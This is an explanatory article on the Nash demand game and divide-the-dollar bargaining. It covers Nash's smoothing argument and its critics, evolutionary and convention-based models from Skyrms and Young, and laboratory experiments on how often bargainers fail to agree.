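# The Nash Demand Game and Divide-the-Dollar

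## What is the Nash demand game, and how did Nash choose among its equilibria?

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players simultaneously name the payoffs they want. If both demands can be met together, each player gets exactly what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs, which are what they would have had without a deal. John Nash published the game in 1953, and it is still the simplest model of a common problem in which two parties would both gain from any of many possible agreements but prefer different ones.

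In the simplest version, divide-the-dollar (or divide-the-cake), the players ask for shares of one dollar and the disagreement payoffs are zero. If they demand 40 and 55 cents, each gets what they asked for and the last 5 cents go to nobody. If they demand 50 and 55 cents, the total exceeds a dollar and both get nothing. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, find the abandoned 5 cents an odd result for successful bargaining and prefer to divide the whole dollar in proportion to the demands. Nash's rule has the practical advantage of keeping the mathematics short, because the other player's demand affects a player's payoff only through whether the two demands are compatible.

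The general version replaces the dollar with a feasible set S, which contains every pair of payoffs the two players could reach together. The players demand x₁ and x₂. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) give player i a payoff of xᵢ if the pair (x₁, x₂) lies in S and zero otherwise, using zero as the disagreement payoff for convenience. They assume that S is convex, so any average of two feasible pairs is also feasible. For the dollar, S is every pair of non-negative demands with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

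The demand game was the second half of a larger model. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953), each player first commits to a threat, an action that the player must carry out if the talks fail. The players learn each other's threats and then make their demands. The threats fix the disagreement payoffs, so a player can gain by choosing a threat that leaves the other with a poor fallback. But players can't choose threats sensibly without knowing how the demand game will end, so Nash needed that game to have a single solution. An earlier version with the same title appeared in 1950 as paper P-172 of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It already contained both of his routes to a solution, one through axioms and one through a model of the negotiation.

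### Too many equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose player 1 demands 70 cents and player 2 demands 30. Player 2 would get less by asking for less, and nothing by asking for more, because the demands would then total more than a dollar. The same is true for player 1. This reasoning applies to 50–50, 99–1 and every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly one dollar, so the game has a continuum of equilibria. All of them are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

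If one player expects a 70–30 split and demands 70 cents, while the other expects 40–60 and demands 60, the demands total $1.30 and both players get nothing. Yet each demand is part of an equilibrium and is the best reply to what that player expected. Equilibrium selection is the task of working out which equilibrium players will or should reach, and the demand game is about as pure an example of it as possible.

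Some equilibria end in disagreement. If both players demand the whole dollar, neither can gain by demanding less, because the other's demand still leaves nothing.

Players can also randomise. Suppose each demands 0.3 of the dollar with probability 3/7 and 0.7 with probability 4/7. A demand of 0.3 is always compatible with the other player's demand, so it yields 0.3 for certain. A demand of 0.7 is compatible only when the other player demands 0.3, so it yields 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 on average. No other demand does better, since one between 0.3 and 0.7 succeeds exactly as often as 0.7 but yields less, and one above 0.7 never succeeds. This is therefore also an equilibrium, but a wasteful one. Each player expects only 30 cents, so 40 cents of the dollar are lost on average. About 33 of those cents are lost because both players demand 0.7, which happens with probability 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49, or about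 a third of the time. The other 7 are lost because both sometimes demand only 0.3.

Malueg (2010), in *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game*, showed that the two players' sets of possible demands must be balanced in such equilibria, meaning that each demand in one set has a partner in the other that brings the sum to exactly one. A huge variety of sets meet this condition. In one family that Connell and Rasmusen work out, each player makes the lowest demand, a, with probability a/(1 − a) and spreads the rest of the probability over all demands up to 1 − a, with density a/(1 − x)² at demand x. With a = 0.3, each player again expects 0.3, but the demands now sum to more than one in about a quarter of plays.

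The mixed equilibria are arguably the realistic ones, because random play produces the kind of disagreement seen in experiments, where people fail to coordinate on one of the efficient splits. Apart from equilibria with demands that no sensible player would make, the only non-random equilibrium with disagreement is the one where both players ask for everything, which is not how people in experiments fail to agree. But a player who expects the opponent to randomise in this way is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.7, and so has no positive reason to choose between them with the required odds of 3/7.

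### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash already had a candidate for the right division, from a paper he wrote as an undergraduate for a course in international economics. He listed properties that any reasonable settlement should have, which Harold Kuhn summarised in the Nobel seminar *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Rescaling a player's utility should not change the outcome. The outcome should be efficient. Removing options that the players would not have chosen should make no difference, and a symmetric problem should have a symmetric answer. Only one rule has all these properties, and it is now called the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the feasible pair of utilities (x₁, x₂) that maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs.

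If player 1 gets x dollars and both players value money in proportion to its amount, the product of their utilities is x(1 − x), which is largest at one half. Now suppose player 1 values x dollars at √x, so that each extra cent matters less to him than the one before, while player 2 still values money in proportion to its amount. The product becomes (1 − x)√x. Its derivative is zero where 1 − x = 2x, so player 1 gets one third of the dollar and player 2 gets two thirds. The square root makes player 1 averse to risk, which reduces his share. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also finds that risk aversion reduces a player's share, using a different model in which a tougher stance always carries some risk of breakdown.

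The axioms describe a good settlement but do not explain why two people who choose their demands without knowing each other's would reach it, when every other exact split is also an equilibrium.

### Smoothing

Both players get all they asked for if their demands total exactly one dollar, but they get nothing if the total is even slightly higher. Nash replaced this sudden drop in the payoffs with a steep slope, found the equilibria of the altered game, and then made the slope steeper and steeper to see how those equilibria changed.

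Let player i's payoff be xᵢh(x₁, x₂), where h equals 1 whenever the demands are compatible and falls quickly but continuously towards zero outside the feasible set. One can read h as the probability that the demands will turn out to fit. Player 1 chooses x₁ to maximise x₁h, player 2 chooses x₂ to maximise x₂h, and setting the two derivatives to zero gives

h + x₁ · ∂h/∂x₁ = 0 and h + x₂ · ∂h/∂x₂ = 0.

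For the dollar, let h depend only on the sum of the demands, s = x₁ + x₂. Then both derivatives of h equal h′(s), and the conditions become x₁ = x₂ = −h/h′, so the demands must be equal. If they were 70 and 30 cents, one more cent would be worth the same to either player and would raise the risk of a clash by the same amount, but the player asking for 70 cents would have more than twice as much to lose. The gain from the extra cent therefore could not exactly offset the added risk for both players, as the conditions require.

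A particular h shows the limit at work. Take h = exp(−(s − 1)²/ε) when s exceeds 1, where ε is a small number that sets the width of the slope. Then h′ = −2(s − 1)h/ε, and each demand equals ε/(2(s − 1)). Each demand is also half of s, so

s(s − 1) = ε.

With ε = 0.01, the demands sum to about 1.0099, so each player demands about 0.505, and the demands fit about 99% of the time. With ε = 0.0001, each demands 0.50005, and as ε goes to zero the demands go to one half. The demands always sum to slightly more than one, because this h falls so gently at first that a tiny excess barely lowers the chance that they fit. The equilibrium in which both players demand everything also disappears. Since h never reaches zero, a player who faces an outrageous demand still does better with a moderate one.

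The argument does not depend on this h or on the dollar. Take the pair of demands that maximises x₁x₂h. With x₂ fixed, x₁ also maximises x₁h, so player 1 has no better reply, and the same holds for player 2. The pair is therefore an equilibrium of the smoothed game. As h falls more and more steeply outside S, the pair approaches the point of S where x₁x₂ is largest, which is the Nash bargaining solution. For a set with a smooth edge, Duman and Trockel write γ for the factor by which the demands overshoot S. For the corresponding h, they again obtain γ(γ − 1) = ε, and the equilibrium demands are γ times the Nash bargaining solution. In the square-root example with ε = 0.01, player 1 demands a utility of 0.583 instead of 0.577, and player 2 demands 0.673 instead of 0.667.

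Nash sketched this argument without stating a full theorem, which the economist Eric van Damme supplied in 1987. In van Damme's version, h can be any continuous, positive function that equals 1 on S and for which both h and x₁x₂h are below ε at distances greater than ε from S. An equilibrium of the original game is "H-essential" if, for every sequence of such functions with ε shrinking to zero, some sequence of equilibria of the smoothed games converges to it. Only the Nash bargaining solution is H-essential. This is a demanding test because it covers every such sequence. By contrast, as van Damme pointed out at the Nobel seminar, Reinhard Selten's better-known trembling-hand perfection requires an equilibrium to survive only some small perturbation.

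What might h stand for? Nash mentioned uncertainty about the information the players have and about the utility scales. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, offers a homelier case: traders in an online market who do not know the program's rounding rules or its bugs. Van Essen also reports a complaint that Nash made the perturbation to measure for this one game. Carlsson (1991), in *A bargaining model where parties make errors*, tried to meet it by putting the noise in the demands themselves. A buyer and a seller each submit a price, a bounded random error shifts each price, and they trade if the buyer's shifted price is at least the seller's. (Random errors can also select an equilibrium by a quite different route, when a whole population plays again and again.)

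According to Van Essen, Carlsson's algebra is wrong. With bounded errors, the payoff formula depends on how far apart the two prices are, but Carlsson used a single formula throughout. Van Essen repairs the idea for a simple case in which errors are uniform between −z and z and both traders value money in proportion to its amount. There is then exactly one equilibrium with trade, and it converges to an equal split as z shrinks. For a surplus of one dollar and errors of up to 5 cents, Van Essen's equations put the seller's price at about 46 cents and the buyer's at about 54, so each trader claims a little less than half to leave a margin for error. But if the seller asks for more than the whole surplus and the buyer offers less than nothing, both by more than the largest possible error, no trade ever happens and neither can gain by changing only their own price. Bounded errors therefore still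 allow an equilibrium in which both traders refuse to trade, which Nash's own smoothing rules out.

### Does smoothing settle the matter?

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote of his argument that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Their doubt is fair, because players in the original game know exactly how much they can demand between them before both get nothing, and a 70–30 split is still an equilibrium for them. Facts about the smoothed game, including how people play it in experiments, are not automatically reasons to act in the original. The natural reply is that real bargainers seldom know to the cent what the other side can accept or what there is to divide. On this view, they are playing the smoothed game, and the original is a simplification that should have the same answer.

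That reply doesn't settle which smoothed game the players are in. Duman and Trockel noticed that nobody had checked whether the other equilibria were stable in the same sense. They picked a weight α between 0 and 1 and smoothed unevenly, with payoffs x₁h^(1/(2α)) for player 1 and x₂h^(1/(2(1−α))) for player 2. At α = 1/2 this is Nash's smoothing. At other weights the demands are in the ratio α to 1 − α, and their sum s still satisfies s(s − 1) = ε when the players are dividing a dollar. With α = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the players demand about 0.707 and 0.303, and as ε goes to 0 they split the dollar 70–30. Every efficient division that gives both players something is the unique stable one for exactly one value of α. Duman and Trockel conclude that only its symmetry distinguishes the symmetric solution from the others.

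Defenders of Nash have a good answer, I think it is fair to say a better one than Duman and Trockel allow.

If h is the probability that the demands fit, it must be the same for both players, because demands fit for both or for neither. Uneven exponents violate this condition. At α = 0.7, where h is 0.9, player 1's payoff shrinks as if the chance of success were 93% and player 2's as if it were 84%, and both cannot be correct. Nash's approach does not require h to be symmetric. Even if h falls faster when player 1 demands too much than when player 2 does, van Damme's theorem still holds, because it requires only that the same h multiply both payoffs.

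But players can disagree about the odds. One side may have seen the accounts when the other has not, and in the uneven model the player who is less worried about a clash gets more. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the 1950 paper with the axioms, Nash assumed that the bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill", and a defender of smoothing can assume the same here. Equal treatment is then a premise, which is most of what Duman and Trockel wanted to establish. Smoothing gives a reason to expect the Nash bargaining solution only from players who share one estimate of what is feasible. The journal version of *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* adds that Nash's theory of which threats to choose depends on the same premise, because it takes the symmetric solution of the demand game as given.

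The equilibrium selected also depends on what happens after incompatible demands. In *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, Anbarci and Boyd (2011) let the game continue with some probability. If it continues, one of the two demands is chosen at random and implemented. The most robust equilibrium is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible utility. In the square-root example, player 1 gets about 38 cents under this solution and 33 under Nash's.

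The newest treatment, *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026), shows how much depends on the shape of h at the limit. It studies games in which players may be unable to satisfy their own constraints. It replaces the constraints with a penalty ρψ subtracted from each payoff, where ψ measures the violation and ρ is a weight, and defines a solution as whatever the equilibria approach as ρ grows without bound. Nash's limit takes this form in logarithms. Since log(xᵢh) = log xᵢ + log h, multiplying xᵢ by h = exp(−ρψ) subtracts ρψ from log xᵢ. If both players face the same ψ, van Damme's H-essential equilibrium is always among the solutions.

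The Nash bargaining solution need not be the only division that survives a particular smoothing. When ψ is the plain distance from the feasible set, Reulke and colleagues find that every exact split of the dollar survives. The corresponding smoothing is, up to a constant, h = exp(−ρ(s − 1)), which is continuous but falls most steeply just as the demands begin to exceed a dollar. A player with share x who asks for δ more then expects (x + δ)exp(−ρδ), which is less than x whenever x is above 1/ρ. With ρ = 100, every split that leaves each player more than one cent is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. The Nash bargaining solution is still the only division that survives every smoothing in van Damme's class, but under this particular kind of uncertainty almost every exact split remains an equilibrium, so the two players can still make incompatible demands.

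## Can evolution or social learning explain equal shares?

Two strangers who know only the rules of the demand game cannot tell which split the other expects, but people who have played before, or watched others play, can rely on what has worked. Evolutionary game theorists therefore study a large population in which successful demands spread through reproduction or imitation, and work out which demands remain.

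The philosopher Brian Skyrms built the best-known model of this kind in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Players meet in random pairs to divide a cake. Each has a fixed demand, and demands that yield more cake become more common. If everyone demands 60%, everyone gets nothing, and a newcomer who asks for 30% does better. If everyone demands 30%, a newcomer who asks for slightly more does better. A population that demands 100% is in equilibrium, but a few newcomers who ask for 45% will sometimes meet each other and get something. Only a demand for half can last when the whole population makes it. A 70–30 split is impossible in such a population because it requires two players to make different demands.

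### Bargaining with strangers

A population can also settle into a mixture of demands. In Skyrms's simplest version, a share x₁ of the population is modest and demands 1/3, a share x₂ is greedy and demands 2/3, and a share x₃ is fair and demands 1/2. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* (2000), gives their average payoffs:

U₁ = 1/3, U₂ = (2/3)x₁, U₃ = (1/2)(1 − x₂).

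A modest demand always fits, a greedy one fits only with a modest one, and a fair one fits with anything but a greedy one. The shares then follow the replicator dynamics,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū),

where Ū is the average payoff in the whole population. A demand that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less declines.

This process has two stable outcomes. In one, everyone demands half. In the other, half the population is modest and demands 1/3, while the other half is greedy and demands 2/3. Greedy players succeed in half of their meetings, so they average 1/3, the same as modest players. A newcomer who demanded half would also succeed in half of all meetings, but would average only 1/4 and die out. On average, a third of the cake is wasted, because a quarter of meetings pair two greedy players, who get nothing, and another quarter pair two modest players, who leave a third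 of the cake unclaimed.

This unequal population is a counterpart of the mixed equilibria in which each player randomises between a high and a low demand. Unlike those equilibria, it also provides a reason for the odds. If greedy players come to exceed half the population, they earn less than 1/3 and their proportion shrinks again.

Which outcome is more likely depends on where the population starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points for a game in which players divide ten dimes. The last column of the table below follows from the proportions at which the two demands earn the same payoff.

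| Final population | Runs out of 100,000 | Meetings that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 0% |
| Some demand 4, some 6 | 27,469 | 11% |
| Some demand 3, some 7 | 8,801 | 33% |
| Some demand 2, some 8 | 1,483 | 56% |
| Some demand 1, some 9 | 38 | 79% |

Between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division, depending on how finely the money was divided. The worst outcomes are rare, and about 7% of meetings across all the runs would fail in the end. But Alexander and Skyrms acknowledged that an explanation of equal shares is weak if it works three times in five.

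### Bargaining with one's own kind

Skyrms's remedy was to drop the assumption that pairs form entirely at random. Relatives, for example, may behave alike and also meet unusually often. Let a player of type i meet the same type with probability xᵢ + e(1 − xᵢ) and any other type j with probability (1 − e)xⱼ. Pairing is random at e = 0, and at e = 1 everyone meets only their own type. Modest players still earn 1/3, but the other payoffs become

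U₂ = (2/3)(1 − e)x₁ and U₃ = (1/2)[x₃ + e(1 − x₃)] + (1/2)(1 − e)x₁.

Suppose the population has only greedy and modest players. The two types earn the same when (2/3)(1 − e)x₁ = 1/3, so (1 − e)x₁ = 1/2. A rare fair newcomer then earns an average of 1/4 from modest players and e/2 from other fair players. Fair players can invade when e is above 1/6, because this total then exceeds the 1/3 that the others earn.

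At e = 1/5 the newcomer earns 0.35. Skyrms proved that at this level fair players earn more than average in every mixed population that includes them, so their share of the population grows until everyone demands half. The proof requires only that demands with above-average payoffs spread, so it also applies to many other models of learning.

Alexander and Skyrms showed how such correlation could arise without being assumed. They placed 10,000 simulated players on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with each of eight neighbours. Players then copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more. Everyone came to demand half in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. All the exceptions started with fewer than 17 players demanding half. The result depended on keeping the same neighbours. When each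 player instead met a new random set of players every round, equal division prevailed only 68% of the time.

Groups of fair players, who each demand five dimes, grow at their edges. A fair player just behind the edge has eight fair neighbours and collects 40 dimes in total. A player at the edge who demands six gets nothing from three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five, so nobody copies that demand. A player who demands nine can collect 45 from five neighbours who demand one or less, and others do copy it. But the imitators then meet each other and get nothing, and fair players soon regain the lost positions.

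### Why would like meet like?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that only fair players have a reason to seek each other out, because modest players do equally well against everyone and greedy players should avoid each other. With a correlation of 0.2 for fair players alone, the unequal population became stable again.

The payoff formulas show why. Greedy players no longer meet each other unusually often, so the unequal population is again half greedy, and a fair newcomer earns 0.30 instead of 0.35. If greedy players also avoid each other with a strength of 0.2, they make up five eighths of the population, and the newcomer's payoff falls to 0.25. In the simulations, this avoidance enlarged by about 67% the set of starting points that led to inequality. A cost for searching for partners enlarged it by roughly another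 13%.

Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, expected the same result if people choose their partners, but added a rival strategy that Skyrms had left out. A player who tosses a coin to decide whether to demand 1/3 or 2/3 earns 1/3 on average against others who do the same. A fair newcomer, who demands 1/2, averages only 1/4 against them, so a population of coin-tossers can also keep fair players out, at least when pairing is random.

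Skyrms replied in 2000 that the result at e = 1/5 survives small changes to the pattern of pairing. He accepted that large changes can bring the unequal population back, and that a full explanation would need independent evidence of the correlation. He also suspected that much stronger partner choice would make the unequal population unstable again. One reason to think so is that a fair player who meets other fair players more than two thirds of the time earns more than 1/3, whatever everyone else does. The disagreement is therefore about how easily people could recognise and choose their partners when the norm arose, which neither side had measured.

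### Behaviour or justice?

The critics also doubted that early humans played anything like this game. Barrett and colleagues found it implausible that people made simultaneous claims and got nothing if the total was too high. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, pointed out that one animal was usually strong enough to take what it wanted, and that weaker animals could respond by forming alliances. Skyrms's version includes a referee who keeps the cake when the claims add up to more than all of it, and Kitcher asked why such a powerful referee wouldn't just take the cake anyway.

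D'Arms and colleagues suggested a looser reading, in which food spoils while two people argue or the harm from a fight outweighs the value of the food, so the game may be fairly common. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, defended the wider claim that the demand game matters at least as much to a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. The demand game also treats the cake as a windfall. Wagner, in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, had players cooperate to produce the good before dividing it, and found that equal division became more likely.

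A model that correctly predicts what people demand might still not explain their sense of justice. Kitcher observed that Skyrms's model could explain why people ask for half, but not why they feel a kind of resentment toward someone who asks for more that they don't feel toward other rivals. Barrett and colleagues suggested that people may ask for half merely because they expect the other player to think as they do. They added that when one person needs the good more or did more to produce it, many people consider an unequal split just.

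Skyrms replied that his original claim, "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation", was deliberately modest, which largely concedes Kitcher's point. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026), comes closer to what Kitcher wanted by letting preferences evolve. Torsell asks whether a dislike of inequality can survive in a variant of the demand game where people who have it compete with selfish people.

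### Precedent and rare mistakes

In all these models, anyone may meet anyone, and nobody has a fixed role. People with fixed roles, such as landlords and tenants, can sustain a custom of splitting 70–30. The economist H. Peyton Young analysed such customs in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993).

In each period of Young's model, a member of one group bargains with a member of the other. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands and makes the demand that would earn the most on average against that sample. With a small probability ε, a player makes a random demand instead. Once landlords have demanded 70 cents and tenants 30 for as far back as the records go, each group always sees the same demand from the other, so everyone repeats the custom. Young calls this a convention, and only random demands can end it.

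Suppose that demands are in whole cents and each player samples 200 past demands. If some tenants have mistakenly asked for 31 cents, a landlord who demands 70 will sometimes get nothing, while one who demands 69 is safe. Three such mistakes in the sample are enough to make 69 the better demand, because demanding 70 would then yield an average of 70 × 197/200 = 68.95 cents. A tenant with 30 cents loses less when bargaining fails, and so gives up a cent only after seeing seven excessive demands. At 50–50, either side gives up a cent after seeing four, so four mistakes can upset the equal convention, one more than the 70–30 convention requires.

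Mistakes in the other direction matter less. Tenants who mistakenly ask for too little might tempt a landlord to demand more than 70, but even if they ask for almost nothing, they must make up about 70% of the sample before the higher demand is worth the risk.

Each additional mistake needed to upset a convention multiplies the probability of an upset by about ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset, which is called stochastically stable.

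For the general case, let the landlord's utility from a share x be u(x), let the tenant's utility from the rest be v(1 − x), and let their samples contain n₁ and n₂ demands. If demands move in small steps of δ, the number of mistakes that makes each side give way is roughly

n₁δ · u′(x)/u(x) for landlords and n₂δ · v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x) for tenants.

As the landlords' share x rises, their number falls and the tenants' number rises, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. With samples of the same size, the two are equal where u′/u = v′/v, which is the condition for maximising the product u(x)v(1 − x). As the steps become finer, the stochastically stable convention approaches the Nash bargaining solution, although nobody in the model knows the other side's utilities or tries to maximise a product.

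With samples of unequal size, the convention instead maximises u(x)^n₁ · v(1 − x)^n₂. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount and landlords sample twice as many demands as tenants, landlords get two thirds of the dollar. A few mistakes make up a smaller share of a larger sample, so better-informed players are slower to give way. Uneven smoothing with a weight of 2/3 selects the same division, but here the weight comes from how much each side knows.

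The weakness of this explanation is that equal shares may take too long to emerge. Alexander and Skyrms considered a single population of 10,000 in which a third demand six dimes and the rest demand four. To move the population towards equal shares, 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to switch to demanding five at the same time. If players switch only through rare and independent mistakes, that could take longer than any society lasts.

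The selected convention can also depend on how people make mistakes. Young assumed that all mistakes are equally likely. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) instead uses the logit rule, under which the probability of a demand is proportional to exp(βπ), where π is the expected payoff and β measures how closely people keep to their best choice. People therefore make a mistake less often when it lowers their expected payoff more. The Nash bargaining solution still emerges under this rule.

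The selected division is more equal when people experiment only with demands that would benefit them as a new convention. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call this the intentional logit rule. Under the ordinary rule, some of the moves from equal shares towards the Nash bargaining solution come from mistakes by the side that loses from the change, and the intentional rule excludes those mistakes. The risk-averse player with utility √x, who gets only 33 cents under the Nash bargaining solution, would therefore get a larger share.

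### How unequal groups arise

Groups can acquire roles even if only a label distinguishes them. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, gave each simulated player one of two tags that had no effect on payoffs. Players demand 30, 50 or 70 units out of 100. They remember a fixed number of recent demands by opponents with each tag and choose the best reply to those memories, but occasionally make a random demand. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes one possible outcome in which players with the same tag share equally, but when players with different tags meet, those with one tag always demand the large share and those with the other demand the small one.

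Chance can start such a pattern, and the players' replies then keep it going. Suppose more than 40% of the opponents a player remembers from the other group demanded 70, and few demanded 30. Demanding 50 then yields less than 30 on average, so the player demands 30. Players in the other group remember these low demands, and once demands of 30 make up more than five sevenths of their memories, their best demand is 70.

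Young's way of counting mistakes implies that equal division between the groups should still prevail eventually. A player who demands 70 lowers their demand once two sevenths of remembered opponents have asked for 50, while a player who demands 50 does so only once two fifths have asked for 70. But with long memories and rare mistakes, either pattern can last a very long time.

Signals that players can choose have a different effect from fixed tags. Skyrms's 2007 lecture reports that costless signals greatly increase the number of starting points that lead to equal shares, because the signals temporarily help cooperative players find each other.

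Later work added differences in group size. Cailin O'Connor, in *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), and Justin Bruner, in *Minority (Dis)advantage in Population Games* (2019), studied a minority whose members learn to deal with the other group faster than majority members do, because they meet the other group more often. If a tenth of the population belongs to the minority and pairs form at random, 90% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, but only 10% of a majority member's are with the minority.

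Suppose the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and each is equally common at first. A demand of 40 always succeeds and so earns 40, while demands of 50 and 60 earn about 33 and 20 on average. The minority therefore learns to ask for 40 before the majority has adjusted, and the majority then learns to ask the minority for 60. When high demands earn the most at the start, fast learning can help the minority instead.

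## How often do people fail to agree, and can different rules prevent it?

People come to laboratory experiments with their own habits, whereas simulated players follow whatever learning rule the modeller gives them. How often people fail to agree depends largely on whether they expect the same division, and experimenters can create a shared expectation with a few minutes of practice.

Only games with simultaneous demands provide direct evidence of how often players fail to agree in the demand game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, so they fail to agree only when the second player deliberately refuses a known offer. In free negotiation, people can keep talking until they find a division that suits them both. Players in the demand game choose without knowing each other's demands, so they can make incompatible demands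 even when each would have accepted what the other wanted.

### Steering students towards a division

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested a smoothed demand game on 252 students at the University of Michigan. Demands that overshot the feasible set by less than 10% still had some chance of success. The students sat in groups of 12 and played 10 practice rounds against the computer, then 40 real rounds against each other. They changed partners every round and took turns as player 1 and player 2. They demanded lottery tickets, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10 in a draw held after every ten rounds. Using lottery tickets instead of money is a standard way to remove the effect of risk aversion.

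The feasible set was lopsided, since player 1 could get up to 10 tickets and player 2 only up to 5, so four well-known solutions differed. In the practice rounds, the students could see the computer's demands on their screens moving gradually towards one of the four.

| Practice steered players towards | Tickets for players 1 and 2 | Groups | Average of the groups' median demands at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
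| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | 5 | 6.7 and 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.8 and 3.4 | 3 | 7.6 and 3.2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8.4 and 2.9 | 3 | 8.3 and 3.0 |
| Largest total | 9.9 and 2.1 | 5 | about 8.5 and 2.8 |

The students began the real rounds fairly close to whichever division they had practised, but neither equal gains nor the largest total lasted. Equal gains failed because, at that point on the edge of the feasible set, player 1 can ask for almost four tenths of a ticket more if player 2 gives up one tenth. Some player 2s asked for a little less than the others, so player 1 could gain by asking for more, and player 2's best reply was then to ask for less. By the last two rounds, a player facing the median demand could typically gain only about 0.03 of a ticket, or a third of a cent, by changing from the median demand for their own role.

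Nash's theory predicts a single equilibrium near the Nash bargaining solution when players can demand any amount. Here they had to demand multiples of 0.1 of a ticket, which created 12 equilibria, from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5. Binmore and colleagues had not expected a tenth of a ticket, worth about a cent, to matter. Each group ended close to one of these equilibria. Incentives ruled out equal gains, but the division a group had practised influenced which equilibrium it ended near. After practising equal gains, player 1's median demand ended between 6.35 and 7.2 in every group. After practising the Nash bargaining solution, it ended between 8.0 and 8.55.

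At any of the 12 equilibria, the demands would fit about 98% of the time or more. Actual demands were more scattered. If they followed a bell curve around the medians, the spreads in the 11 groups from the first three rows of the table give a rough estimate that between 5% and 18% of meetings failed in the last two rounds. Small differences in demands affect how often they fit. In one group, the final medians were 6.9 and 3.45, which fit 98% of the time. If a player 2 had asked for 0.2 of a ticket more, the demands would have fit only 71% of the time.

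After the game, the students said what they thought would be fair. The median answer in each group closely tracked what that group had ended up doing, although the link was much weaker for individuals. Only 35% said that people ought to play fair in such a game, and the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had. At least some of people's sense of justice may follow local custom, even when the custom is only half an hour old. This is relevant to Kitcher's complaint that evolutionary models explain what people demand but not their sense of justice.

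The students' screens showed how much each possible demand would earn on average, which may have encouraged the students to optimise. Binmore and colleagues therefore repeated the equal-gains treatment with five more groups, without this indicator. Player 1's demands drifted even further, to about 7.3 tickets.

### Salience, the Nash bargaining solution or precedent?

When two people divide a dollar on equal terms, an even split is the obvious choice. It is also the Nash bargaining solution and, with equal samples, the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset. Equal demands in such an experiment therefore support all three explanations without showing which is right.

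Unequal demands are more informative, even in a symmetric game, because a learned convention can explain them, while neither the salience of symmetry nor the symmetric Nash bargaining solution predicts them. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) had communities of subjects with equal endowments play a symmetric bargaining game, and conventions of unequal division emerged. The paper also cites the economist Pranab Bardhan's survey of villages in West Bengal, where only two thirds used equal division for rice land and the shares ranged from 3:1 to 1:3. Sharecropping is not a symmetric game, so the survey is weaker evidence, but the variety resembles the landlord and tenant customs in Young's model.

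Another approach is to give the players different disagreement payoffs. If player 1 would have d₁ without a deal and player 2 would have d₂, and both value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash bargaining solution gives player 1

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Raising player 1's disagreement payoff by 20 cents should therefore raise that player's share by 10 cents. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) drew new, unequal disagreement payoffs for each round and told both players what they were. Subjects responded only about half as much as the theory predicts, which would mean about 5 cents in this example. The same happened when subjects could bargain freely instead of making a single demand. The weak response persisted into the late rounds and appeared with both cake sizes, one four times as large as the other.

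Anbarci and Feltovich report that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs explains the weak response, while risk aversion does not. This result seems to conflict with the Michigan experiment, where equal gains collapsed. The results may differ because of what the subjects had time to learn. The Michigan students played one fixed game 40 times. When the disagreement payoffs change every round, an equal split is one of the few precedents that subjects can carry over.

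In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made the test harder by having subjects earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half the cake, so that player would have done worse with an equal split than with no deal. Subjects still responded too little to their bargaining position.

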